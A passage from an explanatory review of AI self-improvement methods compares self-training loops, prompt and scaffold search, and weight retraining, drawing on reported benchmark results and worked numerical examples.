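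The outside check can be a search environment instead of a program. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes a similar loop in which one copy of a model writes questions, another answers them by searching, and both depend on the external search environment.

### A loop that grades itself

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also removed the outside check. It starts with two copies of one model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers them. In each round, the challenger trains for five steps and then writes 8,000 questions. The solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label, which training treats as correct. The loop keeps a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the label. The solver then trains for 15 steps, with a reward for each answer that matches the label.

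The challenger's reward depends on the share p of answers that match the label:

reward = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|

R-Zero's reward for a question is highest when half of the answers to it agree. Unlike Absolute Zero, R-Zero doesn't favour the very hardest questions. This is sensible because when hardly any two answers agree, the question may be ambiguous or its label wrong, and R-Zero has no external check to determine which. A second term lowers the reward for questions worded like others in the same batch.

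Huang and colleagues published scores for each round, some of them on the *R-Zero* project page. The models are Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The first three rows give the average over seven mathematics benchmarks, and the last two give the share of labels that were correct according to Gemini, a stronger model.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, score | 49.2% | 53.4% | 53.8% | 54.7% | |
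| 4B, score | 42.6% | 48.1% | 48.4% | 49.1% | 46.5% |
| 4B, one model in both roles, score | 42.6% | 47.3% | 47.0% | 45.6% | 43.9% |
| 4B, correct labels | | 71.0% | 56.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% |
| 4B, one model in both roles, correct labels | | 63.4% | 46.6% | 32.6% | 33.8% |

The first round produced 84% of the 4B model's gain and 76% of the 8B model's. Rounds 2 and 3 added less than a point each, which could be noise, and in round 4 the 4B model lost 2.6 points. Huang and colleagues found that models of every size they followed eventually declined, the smaller ones sooner, with a 0.6B model peaking after one round.

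Using one model for both roles made results worse from the start. Huang and colleagues suspect this happened because the model was too sure of its answers to questions it wrote itself.

### The generation-verification gap

A model can learn from its own answers if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song and colleagues (2025) named this difference the *generation-verification gap*.

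Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly and, as a verifier, accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 36 correct ones and 12 wrong ones. These form a training set that is 75% correct, so the model can learn from answers that are more accurate than its usual output. If it accepted correct and wrong answers equally often, the training set would be only 40% correct.

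In log-odds the relationship is simple. If p is the share of correct answers, s the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

log-odds of an accepted answer being correct = ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln(s/f)

The second term measures how well the verifier tells correct answers from wrong ones. In the example it is ln(0.9/0.2), or 1.50, and it is zero when s and f are equal. An outside check such as a Python interpreter has an f close to zero, so the term is very large even when the model is weak.

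R-Zero's verifier labels each question by a vote among ten answers, which is often more accurate than a single answer because mistakes tend to differ from one another. Huang and colleagues tested the labels on 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, treating GPT-4o's answers as correct. On the first set, the untrained model was right 48% of the time, and 79% of the labels were right. On the third set, the solver from round 2, which cast the votes under R-Zero's procedure, was right 45% of the time, and 63% of the labels were right. The advantage of voting over a single answer fell from 31 percentage points to 18.

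*A model of the gap.* Yifan Sun and colleagues turned this idea into equations in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*. They measure ability by uncertainty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to an answer, so lower is better. U_s is the average uncertainty of an ordinary answer. U_v is that of a selected answer: the model writes several, discards those that it grades poorly, and keeps the one it is most certain of for its length. Training on the selected answers lowers both quantities at a rate that depends on the gap between them:

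dU_s/dt = −αE

dU_v/dt = −βE

E ≈ kG − b, where G = U_s − U_v

Time t is in epochs, or passes through the training problems. The constants α and β determine how fast the two abilities improve, and k and b how strongly the gap drives them. Sun and colleagues assume that α is larger than β, so ordinary answers catch up with selected ones and the gap closes. The solution for ordinary answers is

U_s(t) ≈ U_s,∞ + (αδ/(α − β)) · e^(−k(α−β)t)

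where δ = G₀ − b/k is the part of the starting gap that training can use up, and U_s,∞ is the limit. Selected answers follow the same curve with β in place of the first α. This is growth toward a ceiling.

Suppose, for example, that ordinary answers start at an uncertainty of 1.0 and selected answers at 0.6. Suppose also that α is three times β, b/k is 0.1, and the usable part of the gap halves every two epochs.

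| Epoch | Ordinary answers (U_s) | Selected answers (U_v) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.775 | 0.525 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.663 | 0.488 | 0.175 |
| 10 | 0.564 | 0.455 | 0.109 |
| Limit | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.100 |

Ordinary answers make half of their total improvement in the first two epochs. If a better verifier had let selected answers start at 0.5 instead of 0.6, ordinary answers would end at 0.40 instead of 0.55. But if ordinary answers started worse, at 1.1, and selected answers still started at 0.6, the equations would also give a better final value for ordinary answers, 0.50 instead of 0.55. This is because in the equations a wider gap between the two improves both abilities further, whatever caused it. That is hard to believe as a general rule, and probably reflects a limitation of the model.

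In experiments with Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, curves of this shape explained over 90% of the variation in uncertainty across ten epochs. Many other levelling curves would probably fit ten smooth points about as well. A model can also become more certain of a wrong answer, so lower uncertainty does not always mean fewer errors. Accuracy did rise in these runs, from 30% to 45% on a set of competition problems and from 73% to 89% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but the model was tested on the same problems it was training on.

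Two further experiments by Sun and colleagues fit the idea of a gap that shrinks with training. In the first, they ran the loop on versions of a one-billion-weight model from different stages of training. The version that had already been through reinforcement learning improved most slowly, with a fitted α of 16, compared with 146 for the least trained version. In the second, they replaced some of the selected answers with DeepSeek-V3's, a much stronger model. This added 1.2 points over self-training alone for Phi-4-mini on the competition problems, and 3.4 for a Llama model. It made almost no difference on GSM8K, where the self-trained models had already reached 89% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 91%.

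### Why gains stop or reverse

The equations can explain a curve that levels off, but not one that falls, as R-Zero's did in round 4. In the equations, the model improves while there is a usable gap, then stops improving.

Wrong labels are the most obvious possible cause of the decline. As the challenger's questions get harder, the vote is wrong more often, and training then rewards the solver for repeating the mistake. GPT-4o judged 79%, 69% and 63% of the labels correct in the first three rounds. Gemini's figures in the table above, from a different sample, are lower, with fewer than half correct by round 3, but they also fall every round.

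Huang and colleagues doubt that label errors alone explain the decline. The 0.6B model began to decline after a round in which 71% of labels were correct, while the 4B model was still improving at 49%, so no single level of label accuracy triggers the decline. Label errors could still be the cause, because a larger model may tolerate more of them. But the 4B model improved even with about half of its labels wrong, which suggests that something else matters too.

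Self-training may stall because the model's questions lack variety. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) argues that a model's own questions drift towards what it already knows, because its underlying knowledge is fixed, and that its biases grow stronger with each round. It reports that both R-Zero and Absolute Zero improve early, then plateau and sometimes decline. If so, checking answers reliably isn't enough to sustain improvement, because it doesn't make the questions more varied.

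In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found this effect in R-Zero. R-Zero's penalty for repetition compares only the wording of questions within the same batch. The penalty fell over the rounds, which looked like growing variety, but the questions increasingly resembled those of earlier rounds and needed the same methods to solve. For instance, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits can need the same method as one about cars and wheels.

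The R-Diverse system keeps R-Zero's loop but stores questions from all earlier rounds. A separate coding model translates each question into a short program that would solve it, and the challenger loses reward if the program resembles earlier ones. About 30% of the solver's training questions come from previous rounds, so that training still covers old skills.

R-Diverse kept improving in mathematics through five rounds rather than declining, but its gains slowed. The 4B model rose from 42.6% to 50.7% after three rounds and 52.6% after five, while the 8B model rose from 49.2% to 55.4% and then 56.5%. The 4B model gained 2.7 points per round over the first three rounds and about one point per round over the next two. The 8B model's gains fell from 2.1 points per round to 0.5. An average that also includes general reasoning tests rose by only 0.4 points over the last two rounds for both models.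 Five rounds is also a short run, with 75 training steps for the solver.

Retraining can also damage old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A scaffold can add a new tool and keep the old one, but every training step changes weights that earlier knowledge may depend on. Zweiger and colleagues tested this by having SEAL learn one passage after another and repeating the questions about earlier passages after each new one. Scores on the earlier passages fell gradually but didn't collapse. The training loop had never rewarded the model for remembering, so adding such a reward might reduce the damage.

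### New abilities or more reliable ones

Many researchers object that this kind of training teaches a model nothing new. The loop can only reward answers the model has already produced, so it may just make occasional successes more frequent, which theorists call *sharpening*.

One way to test the objection is to give the model many attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. For example, an untrained model might solve each of ten problems on 10% of its attempts. After training, it might solve six of them 90% of the time and the other four never. With one attempt per problem, training raises the score from 10% to 54%. With 100 attempts, training lowers the score from nearly 100% to 60%, because the model can no longer solve four of the problems.

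Yue and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their starting models when given one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when given enough attempts. *ProRL* (2025), by a group at Nvidia, found an exception. After a much longer training run on a wider range of tasks, a small model stayed ahead even with many attempts, and it solved some problems that the starting model had failed every time. Both groups used outside checks and didn't have the model invent its own problems, so their results apply to self-training only by analogy. The results suggest that the length of training and the variety of problems affect whether a trained model stays ahead, and R-Zero had a short training run with little variety in its problems.

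R-Zero's own results mostly favour sharpening. After three rounds, the solver answered 61% of the first set of questions correctly, well below the 79% that the untrained model had reached on them by voting. It had learned to give in one attempt some of the answers it could already find by voting over ten. Training on human-written problems with correct answers did little better than training on R-Zero's questions with their unreliable labels: the 4B model averaged 50.6% across seven mathematics scores with the human problems and 49.9% with R-Zero's. This comparison uses slightly different AIME scores from the table above. If the choice of training problems matters so little, the model probably had much of the ability before training.

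The kind of model matters more. R-Zero added only two to three points to OctoThinker, a family built on Llama, compared with five to seven for Qwen. Absolute Zero added 3.2 points to a Llama model with eight billion weights and 10.2 to the Qwen coding model with seven billion. This pattern is consistent with the training drawing out something that Qwen models have more of, although the models differ in other ways too.

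SEAL gives evidence that self-training can both make existing abilities more reliable and add new knowledge. In its second experiment, a Llama model with one billion weights chose the settings for its own training on small visual puzzles, such as whether to add rotated copies of the examples and how fast to learn. Its choices led to a correct solution 20% of the time before the loop and 72.5% afterwards. But Zweiger and colleagues had picked only puzzles that the model could solve with good settings, and settings chosen by people worked every time. On the eight test puzzles, the model therefore became more reliable at making choices that it could already make. In the experiment with passages, training added facts to the weights that the model couldn't reliably recall before. Those facts came from the passages, however, so the model wasn't learning only from itself.

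Absolute Zero is the hardest case to interpret. Training on its coding problems raised mathematics scores by up to 23 points, which shows that the gain isn't limited to the tasks used in training. But the model may already have known the mathematics and become more reliable by learning to work more carefully. The main scores come from one answer per problem, so they can't distinguish greater reliability from new mathematical ability. R-Zero's AIME scores average 32 attempts per problem, but an average doesn't show how many problems went from never solved to sometimes solved.

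The distinction is also less clear on longer tasks. A model that gets each of three steps right 10% of the time will complete all three about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, the model will complete the task 73% of the time. Before training, it could sometimes do each step but, for practical purposes, could not do the whole task. A loop that gave it ten attempts would almost never have found a success to train on.

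## Scaffold gains and weight gains compared on the same tasks

The results in the last two sections don't show whether editing the scaffold or retraining the weights improves performance more. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points on software repairs with one model, and Absolute Zero gained about ten points on coding and mathematics with another. A fair comparison needs the same model, held-out tasks and amount of computing power for both methods.

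The clearest comparison is a crossed design, which tests four agents, pairing the old and new scaffolds each with the old and new weights. The scores in this example are invented.

| | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Old scaffold | 40% | 55% |
| New scaffold | 52% | 60% |

The new scaffold alone adds 12 points and the new weights alone add 15, but together they add 20 rather than 27, probably because they fix some of the same failures. For example, a scaffold that reminds the agent to run the tests before submitting a repair helps less if training has already taught the agent to do so.

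Because of this overlap, the credit for each change depends on which is counted first. Counting the scaffold first credits it with 12 points and the weights with 8. Counting the weights first credits them with 15 and the scaffold with 5. Averaging the two orders gives 8.5 for the scaffold and 11.5 for the weights, which is a reasonable convention but not a measurement. The overlap remains in log-odds, where the separate gains are 0.49 and 0.61 but the joint gain is 0.81, instead of the 1.09 it would be if the gains were additive.

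The joint gain can also be larger than the sum of the separate gains, for example if the new scaffold contains a tool that only the retrained model uses well.

Scaffold changes and weight changes are hard to compare at equal computing power, because finding a change and using it take different amounts. A scaffold that makes five attempts at every task may take little computing power to find, but running it will take about five times as much as a single attempt. Most studies count only the attempts made during the search or training.

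### Written lessons against reinforcement learning

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, compared a method that rewrites prompts with one that retrains weights. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) keeps a pool of prompt versions and works as follows:

1. It chooses a version to revise. For each problem in a validation set, it finds the versions with the highest score. It drops any version that another one dominates, then draws one of the rest at random, favouring those that lead on more problems.
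2. The system attempts a few training problems with the chosen prompts. GEPA collects the full text of each attempt, the score, and any messages from the verifier, such as compiler errors.
3. A language model reads this material, works out which instructions helped or hurt, and rewrites one prompt.
4. The system attempts the same few problems again. If the score rises, GEPA adds the new version to the pool and tests it on the whole validation set.
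5. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the best average validation score.

The first step, much like DGM's lottery, keeps the search from getting stuck on one idea. Over four tasks, GEPA gained 12.4 points with this step and 6.1 points when it always revised the best version instead.

The other method was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, which used 24,000 attempts per task. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B, a small open model, and the scores come from separate test problems.

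| Task | Start | GRPO (new weights) | GEPA (new prompts) | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
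| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA gained 9.6 points on average, while GRPO gained 3.7 using about six times as many attempts. The paper's headline figure of 35 times fewer attempts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts but gained less than two points.

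Most of GEPA's advantage comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. In HotpotQA, the system searches for documents, summarises them, and then searches again. The original prompt for the second search only named the inputs and the output. GEPA's version includes an instruction to search for whatever the first search missed. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. Qwen3 8B could evidently do this once it had the instruction. Reinforcement learning would have had to reach the same behaviour by trial and error, using only scores. GRPO won on AIME, where there is less to explain about the task.

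GEPA learned from written feedback and GRPO only from scores, so the two methods differ in their feedback as well as in what they change. GRPO's settings may also have suited HotpotQA poorly, since it gained one point there after 24,000 attempts. Agrawal and colleagues trained a small set of added weights (LoRA), but they report a similar result when they trained all the weights. Their main results cover three of the four cells in the crossed design and leave out an agent with both changes.

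### Agents that change both parts

Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization*, reported results for all four cells. Their system, Self-HPO, alternates between changing the scaffold and changing the weights. In the scaffold step, the model analyzes its failed attempts and writes six revised scaffolds, one after another, and the loop keeps the best. In the weight step, the model trains by reinforcement learning with that scaffold for 50 updates. The retrained model then writes the next scaffolds, using the tasks it never solved during training.

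The researchers ran two rounds with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, starting from mini-SWE-agent, the same simple scaffold that Live-SWE-agent starts from. They then tested combinations of scaffolds and weights from different rounds on SWE-bench Verified.

| | Original weights | Weights after round 1 | Weights after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 61.0% | 61.7% | 64.4% |
| Scaffold after round 1 | 64.3% | 67.8% | 68.1% |
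| Scaffold after round 2 | 64.5% | 68.6% | 69.5% |

The final scaffold alone adds 3.5 points and the final weights alone add 3.4, but together they add 8.5, which is 1.6 more than the sum of the separate gains. Repeated runs of the same agent often differ by about a point, so the extra 1.6 could be due to chance.

The first round of training added 3.5 points with the new scaffold, which the model had trained in, but only 0.7 with the original one. Much of what the model learned seems to have been how to work in the new scaffold. A weight gain measured with one scaffold may largely disappear with another.

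Wei and colleagues also ran each method separately, so the weights-only model trained in the original scaffold from the start. The table shows gains in points over the starting agent. In two rows, Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, writes the scaffold. In another, the small model is trained to imitate Opus 4.8's successful attempts.

| Change | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
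|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold only | +4.2 | +0.1 | +2.4 |
| Weights only | +6.5 | +2.1 | +3.5 |
| Both | +8.5 | +5.5 | +6.9 |
| Scaffold only, by Opus 4.8 | +8.1 | +2.3 | +6.5 |
| Both, with scaffold by Opus 4.8 | +10.6 | +7.2 | +7.7 |
| Weights only, imitating Opus 4.8 | +4.0 | −4.6 | −9.2 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the scaffold alone gained 4.2 and training alone gained 6.5. These sum to 10.7, more than the joint gain of 8.5, so the two gains overlap in this comparison. In the crossed table, the same system's joint gain slightly exceeds the sum. That table measures what a finished agent would lose if its developers removed one part, and the final weights do badly in a scaffold they never trained with. The separate runs measure what developers would gain by using only one method, and training alone delivered about three-quarters of the joint gain.

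On the other two benchmarks, the joint gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains, most clearly on SWE-bench Multilingual (5.5 against 2.2). But the joint system had the combined budget of both separate runs, which may explain some of its lead.

Other joint systems also beat versions that changed only the scaffold or only the weights. *WHALE* (2026) reports that its joint system beat either method alone by 7.7 to 24.4 points on document search, mathematics and chess puzzles. Some of these domains responded mainly to scaffold changes and others mainly to training, and a small amount of training sometimes helped a stalled scaffold search make progress again. In *JoMoHa* (2026), which also trains the model that writes the scaffold, the joint system scored 97.0%, compared with 89.5% for weights alone and 80.5% for the scaffold alone. All three teams were promoting a joint method, so independent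 replications would be useful.

### How easily a scaffold gain can be luck

In *HELIX*, Fan and Huang (2026) propose a similar cycle of rebuilding the scaffold and retraining the model, but they tested only the scaffold half. They prepared 438 training records but didn't train a model on them. For the scaffold half, they combined parts from four open-source agents into 64 new scaffolds around the core of one agent, Pi. They ran each scaffold once on each of 100 programming tasks, using the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, throughout.

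Pi solved 50 tasks and the best of the 64 new scaffolds solved 52. Only one other scaffold beat Pi, and 23 solved none. Fan and Huang call the result positive but narrow. Even that seems generous, because Pi averaged 52.9 over ten more runs on the same tasks, slightly more than the best scaffold's single score. On 55 SWE-bench tasks with two attempts each, Pi succeeded 81 times, and the two scaffolds that had beaten it succeeded 81 and 80 times.

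Two other scaffolds, which Fan and Huang chose for closer study, held up better. They averaged 54.9 and 54.6 successes per 100 attempts on the programming tasks and succeeded 86 and 83 times on SWE-bench. These gains look real but are only a few points.

Fan and Huang also report that 79 tasks were solved by at least one of the 65 scaffolds, 58% more than Pi solved alone. They acknowledge that no single agent achieves this, because a user would have to know in advance which scaffold to choose for each task. Much of the increase comes from having 65 attempts instead of one, since Pi alone solved 72 of the tasks at least once in ten attempts.

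A scaffold can hide a model's ability much more easily than it can add to it. The 23 scaffolds that solved nothing used the same model as the others. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, looking for prompts that lower the score without contradicting the task. One prompt they found, which contained trivia about honey and dolphins, cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. The model had started ending its answers with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of a number.

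Scaffold edits can produce only small gains on held-out tests. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had five models each try to improve five working agents, all of which ran on a fixed model. The models could test their changes on visible cases. On held-out cases, only 13 of the 25 revised agents beat the originals. No model closed more than 5% of the gap to a perfect score on average. For an agent starting at 40 out of 100, closing 5% of the gap would mean finishing at 43.

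### Whether training supplies what no scaffold can

Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) write in *SIA* that weight updates build a "domain intuition that no prompt or scaffold can instil". Their system uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to improve an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open model. The system edits the scaffold until progress stalls, then switches to training the weights.

They tested it on three tasks. In LawBench, the agent matches each description of a Chinese criminal case with one of 191 charges. In TriMul, it writes a fast program for a step in protein-structure prediction, to run on an Nvidia H100 chip. In the denoising task, it fills in missing values in measurements of gene activity. Higher scores are better in every row.

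| Task | Start | Scaffold only | Scaffold, then weights | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| TriMul (1,500 ÷ running time in microseconds) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1.292 |
| Denoising (quality from 0 to 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

Training improved the results on all three tasks. On TriMul, the running time fell from 12,483 microseconds to 1,017. But Hebbar and colleagues have no weights-only result, and training always came after the scaffold search and used additional budget, so the table can't show how much training would have achieved alone.

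The denoising result is the easiest to check against the claim about intuition. The whole gain came from two lines of code that the trained model wrote, which replace negative values with zero and round the rest to whole numbers, since a cell can't contain a negative or fractional number of molecules. The scaffold search had never tried this. Training helped find the idea, but the idea doesn't have to be stored in weights, because anyone can now put those two lines in a scaffold or state the rule in a prompt.

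The same objection applies to TriMul, where the result is a program that the original model could submit unchanged for the same score. Even on LawBench, the model wrote scripts to classify cases rather than judging them by intuition. Giving the best script to the original model would show whether the improvement depends on the new weights at all.

On LawBench, the system ran each script on the test cases during training and used the result as the reward. The 70.1% is therefore not a held-out score, although the benchmark has 5,332 separate training cases.

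GEPA provides a counterexample on a task much like TriMul. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs for a specialised AMD chip and measured how fully the programs used the chip's vector hardware. The average was 4.3% when the model could revise each program up to ten times, and 16.3% when it could also consult technical manuals. GEPA used relevant sections of the manuals in its search for better prompts. One of the resulting prompts raised the average to 26.9%, with no manuals available during the task and no change to the weights. A prompt can therefore hold a good deal of specialist hardware knowledge, at least when that knowledge has been written down.

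The weaker claim that training may be the only practical method for some skills is more plausible. Skills such as recognising a face consist of thousands of small distinctions that nobody can list, and a prompt has limited room. SIA's three tasks don't test this claim, because each one ends in a short piece of code.

### Cost, reversibility and limits

Scaffold changes take fewer attempts to find than weight changes. Wei and colleagues' first scaffold step tested seven scaffolds on 300 tasks, or 2,100 attempts, and gained 3.3 points. Their first weight step gained 3.5 points and needed at least 12,800 attempts, according to their published settings. That is about six times as many, a ratio similar to GEPA's. This comparison excludes the text that the model generates while writing scaffolds and the computation for the weight updates.

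Fewer attempts normally means faster results, and a developer can use a new prompt as soon as it passes its tests. Individual scaffold changes are also easier to undo, since developers can see in the files which edit added each rule. Developers can restore earlier weights as quickly as an earlier scaffold, but they can't easily remove one unwanted behavior from the new weights and keep everything else.

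Neither kind of gain reliably carries over to other tasks. All the training in Wei and colleagues' experiments used Python projects, and SWE-bench Multilingual covers nine other languages. On that benchmark, the scaffold the small model wrote for itself lost nearly all its benefit, while reinforcement learning kept about a third. But the scaffold by Opus 4.8 did slightly better than reinforcement learning, and imitating Opus 4.8 made the model worse than before on both of the other benchmarks. How developers obtain a change seems to matter at least as much as whether they make it in the scaffold or the weights.

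Scaffolds are clearly easier to move between models than weight changes, since a prompt can be given to any model but new weights work only in the model they belong to. Agrawal and colleagues tested prompts that GEPA had evolved with Qwen3 8B on GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model from another company. GPT-4.1 Mini's average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts evolved with GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Most of the benefit carried over on HotpotQA (27.7 of 31.0 points), but only a third did on AIME (3.3 of 10.0).

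Fine-tuning a model on its best attempts with an improved scaffold can also move lessons from the scaffold into the weights, according to earlier work described in *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026). But in that paper's own experiments, reinforcement learning with the scaffold's rules still in the prompt left the knowledge in the scaffold, probably because a model that can read a rule at every attempt gains little by memorising it. This may also explain why Wei and colleagues' first round of training helped so little without the new scaffold.

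Fixed weights presumably limit what any scaffold can achieve, but a search that stalls hasn't necessarily reached that limit. Wei and colleagues' scaffold-only search reached 64.3% after six candidates and 65.2% after twelve, which looks like levelling off. With the same weights and the same number of candidates, Opus 4.8 found a scaffold that scored 69.1%. The small model had run out of ideas well before it ran out of ability. (The evidence on this point is mixed, since *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* also cites a study in which a small model's scaffold edits were as useful as those of Claude Opus 4.6.)

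Given eight attempts at each task, the starting agent solved 80.0% of SWE-bench Verified at least once, and the final Self-HPO agent solved 84.8%. The combined change to the weights and scaffold therefore increased the share of tasks the agent could solve within eight attempts, not just how often it repeated occasional successes. This result doesn't separate the effect of the new weights from that of the new scaffold.

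### Compute-equivalent gain

In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed another unit for improvements that developers make after a model's main training, including scaffolds. They asked how much more computing power the main training would have needed to produce the same improvement. They called the answer the *compute-equivalent gain*:

compute-equivalent gain = C₁ / C₀

C₀ is the compute used to train the model, and C₁ is the training compute a model without the improvement would need to match the improved model's score. A gain of 2 means the improvement raises the score as much as doubling the training compute would.

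In the invented example, suppose that training with ten times the computing power adds 1.0 to the log-odds of success. The new scaffold added 0.49, so its compute-equivalent gain is 10^0.49, or about 3. The gain from the new weights is about 4, and the gain from both together is about 6.5. If the two improvements were independent, their gains would multiply to about 12, so the overlap appears here too.

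This estimate depends heavily on the assumed effect of more training. If ten times the training compute added only 0.5, the same scaffold would equal a ninefold increase in compute instead of a threefold one. Measuring the effect of training properly requires a family of models that differ in training compute and little else, and few outsiders have one.

The gain can also depend on the model's size. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes experiments on training methods with a small language model of 165 million weights. Three methods that work at any size had a combined gain of about 3.5. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has an estimated gain of 10 to 50, but only at large scale. These figures don't cover scaffolds, but a scaffold's gain can depend on the model in the same way. GPT-5-Nano had a gain below 1, because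 it did worse when Live-SWE-agent had it write its own tools.

Compute-equivalent gain also ignores the cost of finding an improvement and of running the improved agent.

### Whether scaffold gains survive the next model

A scaffold gain might shrink when a better model arrives, because the new model no longer makes the mistakes the scaffold corrects. Suppose the next model in the invented example scores 62% with the old scaffold and 66% with the new one. The new scaffold's benefit has fallen from 12 points to 4. It has also fallen in log-odds, from 0.49 to 0.17, so the higher starting score doesn't fully explain the drop.

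Many scaffold edits look like candidates for this. Opus 4.8's scaffold for the small model in Wei and colleagues' experiments has four main additions:

- It warns the model when time or steps are running out.
- It sends back an empty repair.
- It has the model check that the functions it used really exist.
- If the submitted repair is badly formatted, it recovers the changes from the project's files.

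All four rescue work that would otherwise go to waste, and a more careful model would need them less often.

A newer model can raise scores more than a better scaffold does. Wei and colleagues list public SWE-bench Verified scores for many models with the plain mini-SWE-agent scaffold. GLM rose from 55.4% to 72.8% between versions 4.6 and 5, MiniMax from 61.0% to 75.8% between M2 and M2.5, and Kimi from 63.4% to 70.8% between K2 Thinking and K2.5. The GLM and MiniMax increases are much larger than the 8.1-point gain from the scaffold Opus 4.8 made. But a developer can usually give the new model the improved scaffold too, and these scores don't show whether the scaffold would still help.

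Direct tests suggest that scaffolds often help stronger models too. The scaffold that DGM evolved with one Claude model also helped a newer one. GEPA gained 12.2 points with GPT-4.1 Mini and 9.6 with the weaker Qwen3 8B. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) found that a stronger model adapts readily to a scaffold evolved for a weaker one and often uses it more effectively. Weak models may not use what a scaffold offers. In one study that *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* cites, Qwen3-32B opened the scaffold's written instructions for particular skills in only a quarter of its attempts.

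A better model therefore needs less help but makes better use of the help it gets, and either effect can be larger. Which one is larger probably depends partly on the type of edit. A reminder to submit on time loses its value once the model stops forgetting, while a search tool or a fact about a company's own software stays useful because general ability can't replace it.

Fan and Huang argue that developers should rebuild the scaffold after every model update, since the best scaffold for one set of weights may not be the best for the next. The crossed table from Self-HPO gives this some support. Replacing the round 1 scaffold with the round 2 scaffold added 0.2 points with the original weights, 0.8 with the weights used to write it, and 1.4 with the weights then trained in it. This is the order we would expect if they are right, although differences this small could easily be noise.

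## Whether one improvement makes the next one larger

When an agent improves its own code, the next gain may be larger, because a better agent writes the next edit. It may also be smaller, because the easy repairs are gone. A short formula covers both cases:

x(k+1) = x(k) + c · x(k)^p

Here x(k) is the system's ability after k rounds, c sets the size of the gains, and p describes how the gains depend on ability. Every case in the table starts with an ability of 1 and uses c = 0.2.

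| Round | p = −1 (slowing) | p = 0 (linear) | p = 1 (exponential) | p = 2 (faster than exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.49 |
| 4 | 1.65 | 1.80 | 2.07 | 2.68 |
| 6 | 1.88 | 2.20 | 2.99 | 7.49 |
| 8 | 2.09 | 2.60 | 4.30 | 88.6 |
| 10 | 2.27 | 3.00 | 6.19 | about 552,000 |

When p is below 0, each gain is smaller than the last. At p = 0, ability has no effect on the gain. Between 0 and 1, each gain is larger than the last but growth is still slower than exponential, so improvements can compound without causing an explosion. At p = 0.5, for example, x grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. At p = 1, the gain is always 20% of the current level, and above 1, the percentage itself keeps rising.

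Estimating p from a curve of scores is hard. After two rounds, the four cases lie between 1.37 and 1.49, a difference that would be hard to detect with most of the benchmarks in this field. The estimate also depends on the unit. If x grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so the same history gives p = 1 when measured in x and p = 0 when measured in log x.

### Comparing the old improver with the new one

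A more direct test gives the old and new improvers the same starting agent and the same budget. It only requires ranking the two results, so the choice of unit matters much less.

A system can pass this test and still slow down. Suppose the new improver produces a 30% larger gain than the old one from the same starting agent, but the faults that remain after each round are harder to fix, which cuts any improver's gain by 40%. The next gain is then 1.3 × 0.6 = 0.78 times the last one. Srikanth and colleagues make a similar point about research in general, where increased spending brings diminishing returns. They argue that self-improvement can reverse this only if the improved agents are also better at improving agents.

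DGM's run with a fixed improver was an indirect version of the test. It did worse than the full system, but it also cost less than half as much, and neither run was repeated. Two later projects compared improvers more directly.

### Hyperagents

DGM depends on the idea that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at improving itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* justifies this by arguing that self-improvement is a coding task. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) objects that this reasoning fails outside programming. An agent that gets better at writing poetry, for example, doesn't get better at editing its own code.

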